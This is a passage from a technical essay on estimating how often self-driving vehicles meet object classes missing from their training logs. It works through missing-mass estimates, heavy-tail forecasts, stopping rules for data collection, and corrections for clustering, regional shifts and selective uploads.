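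The forecasts so far assume that every new encounter enters the log. If a team stops adding to its data, the missing mass stays at 12 per million however far the vehicles go. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 100 miles a day, then has about six encounters a day with classes missing from the data, and a fleet of 1,000 has about 60. Squair (2018) drew this consequence from Koopman's work in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a system safety mailing list, noting that events too rare for a test fleet become visible when a company runs many more vehicles.

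The rate of unseen classes per mile falls as the vehicles record new objects. The 1,000 vehicles drive 100,000 miles a day, which would take the example log to two million miles in 20 days. They would then meet 1.5 unseen classes a day if α were 0.2, and 24 if it were 0.8.

A growing fleet can cancel that gain. If both the log and the fleet grow tenfold, the novelty rate per mile changes by a factor of 10^(α−1) and the number of novel encounters per day by 10^α. The fleet then has 1.6 times as many novel encounters per day with α = 0.2 and 6.3 times as many with α = 0.8, although each vehicle is less likely to meet something new. Koopman expects exposure to edge cases to grow as robotaxi companies add vehicles, miles and cities. Under a power law, this should happen even at a company that records everything. The daily total falls only if the fleet grows by a smaller factor than the novelty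 rate per mile falls.

Over the next 20,000 miles, the example vehicle should have 12 encounters with classes now missing from its log. The Good–Toulmin forecast is that these encounters will involve about eight classes, so about eight will be first encounters and four will be repeats. An immediate update after each first encounter would add the class in time for the repeats, but would not prevent the first encounters.

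Updates take weeks or months, and a fleet can meet the same new type of object many times in one evening. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, cite Halloween and Mardi Gras, when novel-looking pedestrians appear everywhere at once. They warn that this clustering can invalidate the assumption that losses stay small between the first failure and the fix.

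Replaying old recordings does not count as new driving. Koopman and colleagues apply to simulation the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which engineers who fix a system until it passes a fixed set of tests remove only the faults those tests can find. A billion simulated miles assembled from the 60 known classes do not change f1 or N in the missing-mass estimate.

### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

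Koopman (2018) considers this process of driving, failing and fixing in two hypothetical worlds. Both start at one surprise per million miles, but one has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude more generally that removing even a large number of defects from an "essentially infinite-size pool" does not materially improve things.

The formulas agree with the example. With 100 equally common kinds, the rate of new surprises after T miles is e^(−T/100 million) of its initial value, so after a billion miles it has fallen to one per 22 billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, the rate takes 69 billion miles to halve. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, equates a billion miles to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, so halving the rate would take about 1,700 such round trips.

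The general conclusion is too strong, however. Both of Koopman's worlds contain a fixed number of equally likely kinds, so neither has the heavy tail that gives the argument its name. A power law has infinitely many kinds, yet with α = 0.2 the rate still falls almost in inverse proportion to mileage. The benefit of further driving depends on α, because cutting the rate by a factor R requires total mileage to grow by a factor of R^(1/(1−α)).

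| Tail index | Driving needed to halve the rate | To cut it tenfold | To cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 18 times | 320 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Suppose that a developer has driven 10 million miles, has fixed everything it met, and still meets one new surprise per million miles. It wants one per 100 million, the interval between critical mishaps that Koopman's slides use as an example. The total mileage needed is about 3 billion if the tail index α is 0.2, which a large fleet could manage, 100 billion if α is 0.5, and 10^17 if α is 0.8. The rate keeps falling in all three cases, so there is no literal ceiling. But when α is 0.8 it falls too slowly for driving alone to reach the target in practice, and Koopman is right that a developer would need some other method.

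A related argument about engineering in general derives the large pool by counting combinations. If any six of a system's 100 subsystems can interact to produce a new kind of problem, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places for a problem to occur, and fixing them one by one would barely reduce the total. (Counting each set of six only once gives 1.2 billion, which is still too many.) If 30 per cent of all failures came from such combinations, spread evenly over them, fixing problems individually could lower the failure rate to 30 per cent of its initial value and then almost no further.

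One reply is that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. The failures people observe in automated cars tend to be simple, such as classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. Counting the rare combinations cannot show whether they cause 30 per cent of failures or 0.001 per cent, because that depends on their probabilities.

Another reply is that a product only has to get below some threshold of failure, and that large software companies do well by fixing problems as they arise. The counterargument is that their software is full of bugs, but nobody dies of them. Fixing problems as they arise works if the rate of unseen failures falls to the threshold at an affordable mileage. As in the formulas, that depends on both the threshold and the tail of the distribution.

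Koopman wrote in 2026 that nobody will catch all the edge cases, and that the question is whether developers can catch enough of them for the rest to be tolerable. He thinks an answer is easily a decade away, if it comes at all, and that remote human assistants are necessary in the meantime.

Anyone who counts a fleet's surprises by kind can estimate how quickly new kinds will become rarer. If f1 kinds have been seen once and f2 kinds twice, 1 per cent more driving lowers the rate of new kinds by about 2 × f2 / f1 per cent. In Koopman's scenario of 100,000 kinds, a billion test miles produce about 990 kinds seen once and five seen twice, so 1 per cent more driving lowers the rate by only 0.01 per cent. In the example log, the same increase lowers it by 1.2 per cent, more than 100 times as much.

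No operator appears to have published these counts. The nearest recent evidence on tails is *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a power law with one or two parameters describes the random variation in how people and automated vehicles drive, especially its rare extremes. This makes heavy tails in traffic more plausible in general, but the paper measures how vehicles behave, so it gives no definite evidence about how often unusual objects such as mattresses and horse-drawn carriages appear.

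### Seeing an object is not yet learning it

The forecasts also assume that one encounter with a class is enough to handle it from then on. Koopman doubts this, citing a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. School buses are a familiar class, so this failure would not count toward the missing mass.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) offer a mathematical reason in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Both are at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They analyse a small neural network that learns from one example at a time. Nine tenths of the examples are of one common type, which has two equally correct answers, and each example gives one of them at random. The rest are rare types, each with a single correct answer.

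After T examples, the signal a network has received about a rare type of probability p is proportional to p × T. The random answers on common examples add noise to the network's parameters, and this noise grows like √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds the noise only when T is greater than about 1/(d × p²), whereas meeting the type once takes about 1/p examples. For a one-in-a-million type and d = 1,000, meeting it once takes about a million encounters, or 20,000 miles, and learning it takes about a billion, or 20 million miles.

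Their final result can be written in terms of the tail index α. They describe the tail by Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common type has a probability proportional to i^(−β). This is a power law with α = 1/β. The trained network's error falls as T^(−(β−1)/2β), which equals T^(−(1−α)/2), while the missing mass falls as T^(−(1−α)). The error's exponent is therefore half that of the missing mass. With α = 0.2, a hundred times more data makes unseen classes 40 times rarer and cuts the error about sixfold. With α = 0.8, the factors are 2.5 and 1.6.

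The model is deliberately simple, and its noise comes from ambiguous driving decisions. Object labels are less ambiguous, since a mattress cannot just as correctly be labeled a trailer. The result also assumes that the network sees each type as often as it appears on the road, but a team can show its one mattress to the detector many times. The halved exponent is probably too pessimistic for object detectors, but it shows that the novelty rate is a lower bound on the failure rate per mile only if the team does more than record data.

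Mobileye automates that work. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an agent built on a model that reasons about images and text. Given a failure of the driving system, Meteor proposes a cause in words, for instance that the system misses pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes and generates artificial ones if it finds too few. If the system does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor adds them to the training data. The paper concludes that the long tail is huge but "enumerable".

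The Meteor paper reports no before-and-after failure rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. By the missing-mass argument, such a search can help greatly with classes that appear once or twice in the recordings. The example log has 19 such classes, and the vehicle meets one of them about every 690 miles, more than twice as often as it meets an unseen class. For a class with no recording, Meteor has no failure to start from, so it can prepare the system only if a generated scene happens to resemble the object.

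## Deciding when enough has been collected

A team that can forecast how many new classes it will meet in the next 20,000 miles still has to decide whether to drive those miles. The simplest stopping rule deals with one class named in advance, and the published rules for driving data largely reduce to it.

### Ruling out a single class

Suppose a team suspects that horse-drawn carriages use the roads in its area, but its log contains none. If carriages account for a share p of all encounters, n independent encounters all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The team can rule out a share of p or more at confidence 1 − δ once this chance falls to δ, which happens at

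n = ln(1/δ) / p.

For 95 per cent confidence, n is about 3/p, because ln(20) is very nearly 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to put an upper limit on how often a complication occurs when no patient in a trial has had it. Ruling out a share of one in ten million takes 30 million encounters, or 600,000 miles at 50 encounters per mile. The example log's million encounters rule out only shares above 3 per million, equivalent to a carriage about every 6,700 miles.

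With a list of 100 suspected classes, the chance of missing at least one is up to 100 times larger than with a single class, so n rises to ln(100/δ)/p. For the same share and confidence, that is 76 million encounters, or 1.5 million miles. Each tenfold increase in the length of the list adds only 23 million encounters. However, the calculation covers only classes that somebody has thought to list.

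### The coupon collector's rule

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for when to stop collecting data that covers types nobody has thought of. They worked with types of traffic scenario, short stretches of driving such as a lane change, a cut-in or an emergency stop, which correspond to object classes here. They treated the search as the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many stickers a collector must buy at random to complete an album.

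1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and divide each type's count by the total to get its probability.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p_new, and scale the other probabilities down so that they all add up to 1.
3. Draw types at random until every type, including the hypothetical one, has come up at least once, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and then as often as it takes to bring the standard error of the average below 1 per cent.
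5. Find S, the number of draws by which a chosen share τ of the runs had finished.
6. Stop collecting if the log holds more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up.

Hauer and colleagues tried the rule on four sets of scenario types. They based the six-type city set on published data from real driving and invented the other three. The table gives S for τ = 95 per cent.

| Scenario types | Probability of rarest known type | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
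|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, 45 types | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Single-class formula, ln(20)/p_new | | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

The bottom row, which is not in their paper, shows that the simulation merely reproduces the single-class formula whenever every known type is much more common than the hypothetical one. (The two highway figures in the last column are 11 per cent too high. A p_new of 0.000009 would produce them almost exactly, so the cause may be a rounding slip.)

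The 30-type city set departs from the formula because its five rarest known types each have a probability of only 0.0001. The chance that S draws contain every type is very nearly the product of 1 − e^(−p × S) over all types, where p is each type's probability. Based on this product, collecting all five of the rarest types would take about 45,800 draws, and adding a hypothetical sixth type at the same probability would raise this to 47,700. Both figures are close to the simulated 46,007 and 47,876.

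Most of those 46,007 scenarios are therefore needed to meet known types again. Hauer and colleagues call that of limited interest, so they added the hypothetical type. In the 30-type city too, about 3,000 scenarios are enough to rule out an undiscovered type that occurs with a probability of 0.001.

When the probabilities come from the log itself, the log can meet the requirement to see known types again only if every known class has at least three encounters. A class met once in N encounters has a raw frequency of 1/N, so the simulation needs about 3N draws to find it again with 95 per cent probability. A class met twice needs about 1.5N, which is still more than the log contains. The example log would need about 5.5 million encounters, or 109,000 miles, and each new class found on the way would raise the requirement again. On a road with a power-law tail, there would always be classes met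 only once, so the team would never stop collecting.

Hauer and colleagues apply the rule to a 45-type highway set that represents 50,000 recorded scenarios. At 99 per cent confidence, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios for p_new = 0.0001, so the team may stop collecting, but 512,982 for p_new = 0.00001. The decision depends almost entirely on p_new, which they admit is difficult to choose in advance.

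### Categories learned from motorway recordings

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to recordings from highD, a public data set filmed by drones above German motorways. They trained a neural network to find the scenario types instead of listing them by hand. The network compresses a three-second scene of up to nine vehicles into a short list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed number of stored patterns, each of which is a category. They trained it on 9,841 scenes with limits of 64, 128 and 256 categories, and with the limit of 256 it used 253.

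| Categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

(Scenes needed at τ = 95 per cent.)

At p_new = 0.001, going from 64 to 128 categories multiplies the required data by nearly eight. Roßberg and colleagues read this as contradicting Hauer and colleagues, who had found that the number of types did not seem to matter. The rarity of the rarest known category explains both results. A category met once among 9,841 scenes requires about 29,500 scenes, so one such category would explain the amount of data required for 128 categories, and two would explain the amount for 253. At p_new = 0.00001, the hypothetical type is far rarer than any known one, so the number of categories makes no difference.

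The figures are approximate. Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations because their formula gave a number in the trillions. The number was apparently that large because they required a standard error of 0.01 scenes, whereas Hauer and colleagues had required 1 per cent of the average. They also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and lane keeping were about equally common. The category frequencies, and therefore p_new, describe that mixture rather than motorway traffic.

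A bigger problem is that the network puts every scene, however strange, into the nearest existing category. No scene can count as new, so the condition that no new type has turned up is always met.

Roßberg and colleagues see strong reason to use few categories, because fewer categories require less data, but they warn that too few would group dissimilar scenes together. With more categories, the network reproduced the recorded scenes more accurately but did not predict lane changes any better. They found no reliable measure for choosing the number of categories.

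### Many rare classes can pass the test together

Suppose a team has recorded 30 million encounters and 1,000 classes are still unseen, each with a probability of one in a hundred million. The team is right to say that no unseen class reaches the one-in-ten-million threshold, since each is ten times rarer than that. But the combined probability of the unseen classes is one in 100,000, so the vehicle will meet one of them about every 2,000 miles. It would meet a single class at the threshold only every 200,000 miles.

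The difference appears in the frequency counts. If 1,000 such classes remain unseen, about 1,350 must exist in total, and the log would contain about 350 of them, 300 exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 300/30,000,000, or 0.00001, which is the true missing mass. Under the coupon collector's simulation, collection would also continue because of the 300 singletons. A team that used only the single-class formula, ignoring the known classes, would stop collecting at this point.

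In real data, new types can keep appearing at a high rate even when each unseen type is rare. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* analyses mutations in tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. In the four cancers it shows, no unseen mutation occurs in more than about 5 per cent of patients, and in breast cancer the limit is close to 1 per cent. New mutations still appear in all four at an almost constant rate as researchers add patients.

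### Stopping on the largest unseen probability

That paper's stopping rule uses a limit on the largest probability of any single unseen class. The limit needs no list of classes, and for a driving log one can derive it as follows:

1. Choose a power r and add up p^r over all unseen classes. The largest unseen probability is at most the r-th root of this sum, because its own p^r is one of the terms.
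2. A class is unseen with probability (1 − p)^N, so the average of the sum is the total of p × p^(r−1) × (1 − p)^N over all classes.
3. The factor p^(r−1) × (1 − p)^N is largest at p = (r − 1)/(N + r − 1). Since the class probabilities add up to 1, the average is at most that largest value.
4. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average by 20 and taking the r-th root gives the limit.

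For the example log, with r = 14, the limit is about 14 per million. This is nearly five times the limit of 3 per million for a named class, because it covers classes that nobody has named. By comparison, Favaro and Naulet's limit on the missing mass was 290 per million.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Encounters needed | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| One named class has a probability below one in ten million | 30 million | 600,000 |
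| The same for each of 100 named classes | 76 million | 1.5 million |
| The same for every unseen class, named or not | 190 million | 3.8 million |

The paper uses presence-absence data, which record the classes that appear in each sampling unit, such as a patient or a bird-survey route. The class probabilities then add up to the average number of classes per unit instead of to 1. For driving, the unit can be a trip. If a typical trip in the example log includes about 30 classes, then with 400 trips the upper limit for each unseen class is about 2.5 per cent of trips. If at most 100 classes can exist, the simpler limit ln(100/δ)/n gives 1.9 per cent. According to the paper, replacing the 100 with the number of classes still unseen would make the limit fail too often, because the log itself determined which classes those are.

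In simulations with 1,500 species, the paper compares its rule, which is based on the largest unseen probability, with one that ecologists use, which stops when the estimated missing mass falls below 1 per cent. The aim was to find every species present in at least 0.5 per cent of samples. When the species were fairly common, the missing-mass rule usually stopped too early, and in one case it missed about 10 per cent of the target species. When the distribution had a heavy tail, it found them all but sampled far longer than necessary. The paper's rule missed almost none in any case.

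This comparison scores both rules on whether they find each common species, which is what the paper's rule was designed to do. For a driving team that cares about the total rate of surprises, the long sampling under a heavy tail is justified, because many rare classes together still hold more than 1 per cent of the probability. The paper also tests the rules with false singletons added, like those that sequencing errors produce. If the share of records that are errors is at least as large as the missing mass the team will tolerate, the missing-mass rule never stops. False singletons barely affect the paper's rule, but for the same reason, genuine singletons barely affect it either.

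A limit on the missing mass also limits the probability of every unseen class. Working in the other direction, from the largest unseen class to the missing mass, requires knowing how many unseen classes there are. A team can calculate the mileage needed to limit the largest unseen probability before it starts, whatever the shape of the tail, but the mileage needed to limit the missing mass depends on that shape. Bringing the estimated missing mass of the example log down from 12 per million to one in ten million would take about 8 million miles if the tail index is 0.2, and about 500 trillion if it is 0.8. When that mileage is out of reach, a limit on the largest unseen class is still useful because it caps how often the same unfamiliar object can recur while engineers prepare an update. With a limit of one in ten million, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day would meet any one unseen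 class at most about every other day on average.

With either rule, checking repeatedly weakens the guarantee. A 95 per cent limit holds for a log whose length was fixed in advance. A team that recomputes the limit every week and stops as soon as it falls below the target will tend to stop in a week when the limit is low by chance. The paper applies its data-dependent limits in this way and claims the same 95 per cent when collection stops. Its proofs cover only logs of fixed length, though the error rates in its simulations stayed at or below 5 per cent. A simple remedy is to set the number of checks beforehand and divide the 5 per cent among them. With ten checks, the example log's upper limit from the standard error rises from 22 to about 26 per million.

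### When an unseen combination cannot occur

A team could instead list everything that might happen and drive until it has seen it all. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong with this approach. The researchers described driving by features such as road type, manoeuvre, signs, oncoming traffic, pedestrians and weather, and wrote a logical formula to detect each one. For example, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if it is on one for at least 80 per cent of the recorded moments. They arranged the features in a tree that excludes some combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, and leaves about 5,000.

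They then ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles each, and analysed every run from each vehicle's point of view. This gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. All combinations of road layout and signs had appeared after 12,233 segments. Of the full set of combinations, about 1,300 (26 per cent) appeared and 3,702 never did.

Some of the 3,702 combinations may be impossible. Schallau and colleagues call their total an upper bound and did not check which combinations can occur, because they had no way to restrict the formulas to realistic traffic. Others may be impossible only in the simulator. For instance, heavy traffic never coincided with a yield sign, and the only junction with a yield sign on their three maps is on a small side road. More simulation on those maps probably would not produce this combination, though it is ordinary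 in a real city.

A rule that requires every combination to appear can run for ever if some combinations are impossible. A team that stops on the missing mass does not have to identify these, because they have a probability of zero and add nothing to it. The number of unseen combinations is a poor guide to their share of the driving. If the segments were independent, each of the 3,702 unseen combinations would have a probability of at most about one in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence for all of them at once. If each had that probability, together they would make up 37 per cent of the driving. The K/(eN) formula, with K = 5,000, limits the average missing mass to 1.6 per cent. Even that is too optimistic, because the 1,104 hours are many views of about eight hours of traffic, so the segments are not independent.

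A short list has the opposite weakness because, like any fixed list of labels, it gives no estimate of what lies outside it. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check 90,000 scenes from the fleet of the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro against 68 kinds of traffic conflict taken from a study of human drivers. This takes little computation and shows which of the 68 a data set lacks.

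### Variety within a known class

A team may have recorded every class and still have seen too little of the variety within one, such as the range from gentle to violent braking. de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, measure this completeness for activities that a few continuous numbers describe. They estimate the distribution of these numbers by placing a small smooth bump on each observation and adding up the bumps. Their measure is the expected squared difference between this estimated curve and the true one, summed over all values. The true curve is unknown, so they approximate the difference from the estimate itself. The measure falls towards zero as data accumulate, and a team stops collecting when it falls below a chosen threshold.

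They tried it on about 2,800 braking manoeuvres, excluding full stops, from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed. For a threshold of 0.003, about 800 manoeuvres were enough if they assumed that deceleration was independent of the other two numbers. Without that assumption, extrapolation gave about 28,000. They suggest a threshold of around 0.001 for studying edge cases accurately. Extending their fitted curves to that value gives roughly 50,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and more than 10 million without it.

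The amount of data needed therefore depends on how the team describes the manoeuvre, much as the missing mass depends on the class list. The measure also gives little weight to extremes such as emergency braking, because squared differences are largest where observations are dense and extremes are rarely observed. De Gelder and colleagues note that some users may care more about which values are possible than about how likely each value is. They compare the question of missing scenario classes to the unseen species problem and leave that question to later work.

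## Testing whether the data represent future driving

Every estimate, limit and stopping rule so far treats encounters as independent draws from one fixed set of class probabilities. Real logs differ from this model because objects come in clusters, cities differ, vehicles upload only part of what they record, and new kinds of object enter traffic. Most of these differences make the estimated missing mass too low, and collecting more data in the same way does not correct the error.

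### Clusters of encounters with the same object

Suppose a second vehicle follows the example vehicle for half its miles and records the same objects. The log grows from 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 encounters, and about six of the 12 singletons become doubletons. The Good–Turing estimate falls to 6/1,500,000, or 4 per million, but the missing mass is still about 12 per million because the second vehicle has found no new class.

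The error can be much larger than this. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) considers a sequence that repeats its previous class with probability 1 − p and otherwise draws uniformly at random from a very large set of classes. An observation can be a singleton only if it differs from the one before it, so the Good–Turing estimate averages at most p. With p = 0.1, the estimate averages at most 0.1, but the missing mass is at least 0.75 if the classes sufficiently outnumber the observations. A longer log does not help if the classes still outnumber the observations by enough.

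A team can detect clustering by checking how often all the encounters with a rare class fall within one trip. In the example log of 400 trips, two of the seven doubletons had both encounters on the same trip. If encounters were independent, each doubleton would have a 1 in 400 chance of this, and the expected number of such doubletons would be about 0.02.

Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by extending the leave-one-out argument. They hide each observation in turn, along with its neighbours within a chosen window, and check whether its class appears in the rest of the sequence. A program needs only the first and last position of each class for this check. In the convoy example, the analyst sorts both vehicles' records by time. Each of the six duplicated classes then adds two observations to the count, and each of the other six adds one, which makes 18 in 1,500,000, or 12 per million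 again.

For the original example log, a window of 1,000 encounters (20 miles) on each side gives 12 + 2 × 2 + 3 = 19 per million, if each cluster fits inside the window. That is one encounter with an unseen class in about 1,050 miles, compared with one in 1,700 miles from the uncorrected estimate. Counting by trip gave one new class in 1,330 miles. The window gives a higher rate because it counts every object in a batch of a new class.

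The window has to be longer than the dependence lasts. In simulations by Pananjady and colleagues, the best windows were 4, 16 and 64 observations for sequences in which each observation repeated the previous one with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With a repeat probability of 0.5, a window of 4 left an error that did not shrink with more data, while windows longer than 8 raised the error only slightly. A long window is therefore safer when a team is unsure how long the dependence lasts. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their upper bound on the mean squared error is proportional to the duration of the dependence divided by the length of the sequence. In the worst case, a million encounters whose dependence lasts about 50 encounters are therefore worth roughly 20,000 independent ones.

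Dependence does not always matter this much. When Pananjady and colleagues sampled passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, every window they tried did about equally well, probably because the same word rarely appears several times in a row in a novel. In *How Good Is Good-Turing for Markov Samples?*, Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman (2024) study Markov chains, in which each item depends on the past only through the item before it. They prove that the uncorrected estimate's error shrinks as fast for one simple family of chains as for independent data, but in their experiments it shrinks more slowly for more complicated chains.

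Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, extend the window method to any sequence whose dependence fades exponentially with distance, including sequences with random duplicates, like the convoy's. They also estimate the probability of classes met once, twice and so on, using windows for rare classes and raw frequencies for common ones.

A vehicle that drives the same route every day breaks even this weaker assumption. If it passes the same llama in a field each morning, the encounters are a day apart, and no practical window covers them all. Counting by site solves this by counting a class once for each stretch of road, however often the vehicle passes. Counting by day is enough if the vehicle will keep to the same streets, because the llama will not be new there. If it will move to other streets, the analyst should count by site, using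 the same formula as for trips.

Clustering also increases the uncertainty of the estimate. Statisticians often measure uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole blocks of data with replacement and recomputing the estimate. This fails for singletons, because drawing a trip twice makes its unique classes look like classes found on two trips. The example log has 15 classes found on only one trip, but resampled logs would have about eight on average, assuming that the other rare classes had each encounter on a different trip.

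A direct calculation avoids the problem. For each trip, let s be the number of classes found on that trip alone. For each pair of trips, let c be the number found on both and on no others. If trips are independent, the same kind of derivation as for single encounters gives

squared error of the count = the sum of s² over trips + 2 × the sum of c² over pairs of trips.

If 15 classes appeared on exactly one trip, five appeared on exactly two, and no classes shared a trip or a pair of trips, the squared standard error is 15 + 2 × 5 = 25 and the standard error is 5. If six of the 15 classes instead came from one trip past a carnival, the squared standard error is 36 + 9 + 10 = 55 and the standard error is 7.4. This raises the 95 per cent upper limit from about 25 to about 30 new classes per 400 trips.

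These limits are based on a normal distribution of the error. Eriksson notes that nobody has proved that the error is normally distributed for forecasts from grouped data, even when each group holds only two items. He proves that the Good–Toulmin forecast of new classes keeps its rate of accuracy with grouped data if the number of classes per group is bounded.

### Driving in a different mix of places

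An estimate based on a log mostly from one city will understate how often a vehicle meets new object types in another. Let p(i) be the frequency of class i in the data and r(i) its frequency in future driving. A log of N encounters lacks class i with probability (1 − p(i))^N, and a missing class makes up a fraction r(i) of future encounters. The average future missing mass is therefore the sum of r(i) × (1 − p(i))^N over all classes.

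The Good–Turing estimate averages the sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i))^(N−1). Counting each singleton as r(i)/p(i) instead of 1 replaces the first factor with r(i):

average of (1/N) × the sum of r(i)/p(i) over singletons = the sum of r(i) × (1 − p(i))^(N−1) over all classes.

The right-hand side equals the average future missing mass for a log one encounter shorter, as in the ordinary case. This method is called importance weighting in machine learning. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) covers the case where only the mix of outputs changes, and weights data by the same ratio of future to past frequency.

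Suppose the example log comes from two cities. City A supplied 95 per cent of the encounters and city B 5 per cent, but half of future driving will be in B. Nine of the 12 singletons occurred in A and three in B.

| | Share of data | Share of future driving | Weight | Singletons | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 9 | 4.7 |
| City B | 5% | 50% | 10 | 3 | 30 |
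| Total | | | | 12 | 34.7 |

The estimated missing mass rises from 12 to about 35 per million, and the distance between encounters with unseen classes falls from 1,700 to about 580 miles.

In practice, the analyst doesn't know that a class met once in B is absent from A. The analyst can instead weight each singleton by the city where the vehicle met it, which gives the same average and requires only the two cities' shares. The same method works for night driving, rain or motorways, if the log records these conditions.

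The weighted estimate is much less certain because most of it comes from three objects. If the vehicle had met one of them in A, the estimate would be 25 per million. In the formula for the squared error, each singleton now counts as the square of its weight and each doubleton as twice the product of its two weights. If one of the seven doubletons came from B and the other six from A, the standard error is 22 per million. The 95 per cent upper limit is then 79 per million, or one encounter with an unseen class in about 250 miles. The limit before weighting was one in 910 miles.

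More driving in B is the best way to reduce this uncertainty. It also finds new classes about six times as fast per mile as driving in A, because the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new class is about 3/50,000 in B and 9/950,000 in A.

*Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (Raghunathan, Valiant and Zou, 2017) generalises this calculation to any number of places and to longer stretches of driving. The method was developed for genetics, where researchers choose which populations to sequence next. It is a version of Good–Toulmin with a separate extrapolation factor for each population. If the populations share no classes, the forecast is the sum of the forecasts for each population, and if they are identical, it is the ordinary Good–Toulmin forecast. For a smoothed version, the paper proves a limit on the relative error that doesn't grow with the number of populations.

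Reweighting cannot correct for a city with no data, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which traces a model's loss of accuracy to specific changes in its data, has to assume that everything possible in the new data was also possible in the old. A city breaks that assumption if it has even one type of vehicle found nowhere else.

Colombi, Argiento and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas*, use a model to share information between two areas, and apply it to ants in two parks in Trieste. They assume that both areas contain the same species in different proportions, so a species missing from one sample may still live there. That assumption might be reasonable for two similar cities, but the model still needs observations from both. They explain that even two areas are difficult because a shared species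 may be missing from both samples, from only the first or from only the second, and the number of species in each group is unknown.

### Vehicles that upload only interesting clips

If a fleet uploads only the clips its software flags as interesting, rare classes will be far more common in its data than on the road. For example, suppose a fleet meets a million objects, and a trigger such as low detector confidence selects clips that show 10,000 of them. The fleet also uploads a random one in 20 of the remaining 990,000, or 49,500. Among the 59,500 uploaded encounters, 11 classes appear once, ten in triggered clips and one in the random sample. Dividing 11 by 59,500 to estimate how often the fleet will meet classes absent from its data gives 185 per million, which is much too high.

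Weighting corrects this too. If the fleet uploads encounters with a class with probability u, the class's frequency in the data is p × u, so the ratio of future to past frequency is 1/u. Survey statisticians know this as the Horvitz–Thompson method. In the example, each triggered singleton counts once and the random one counts 20 times, and the divisor is all the encounters, uploaded or not:

(10 × 1 + 1 × 20) / 1,000,000 = 30 per million.

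The random sample is essential, because a trigger can have blind spots. A detector that confidently labels every horse-drawn carriage as a van never flags one, so u is zero for carriages and no weight can recover them. To make the correction possible, a fleet has to log:

- the miles driven and the objects met, including those it did not upload
- which rule selected each clip, and the probability that an encounter like it would be uploaded
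- the version of each rule and of the detector, with dates
- a random sample of all driving, at a fixed rate that does not depend on what the clip shows.

The versions matter because retraining changes which objects the detector flags. Once engineers add carriages to the training data, the detector becomes more confident about them and flags fewer. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to the software and build further inputs from those that produced something new. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, found that this adaptation had a large effect on its estimates at the beginning of a test run and a smaller one as discoveries slowed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests corrections modelled on the Horvitz–Thompson method and notes that testers can measure the bias during the run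 by comparing predictions with what happens next.

Ecologists disagree about whether to search selectively. Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025), in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*, quote botanists who argue that an experienced collector will find more species than any random scheme, and statisticians who reply that "quantity of data is no substitute for representativeness". Di Biase and colleagues combine both kinds of data. They treat species on the collectors' list as known and use a random sample only to estimate how many species are missing from the list.

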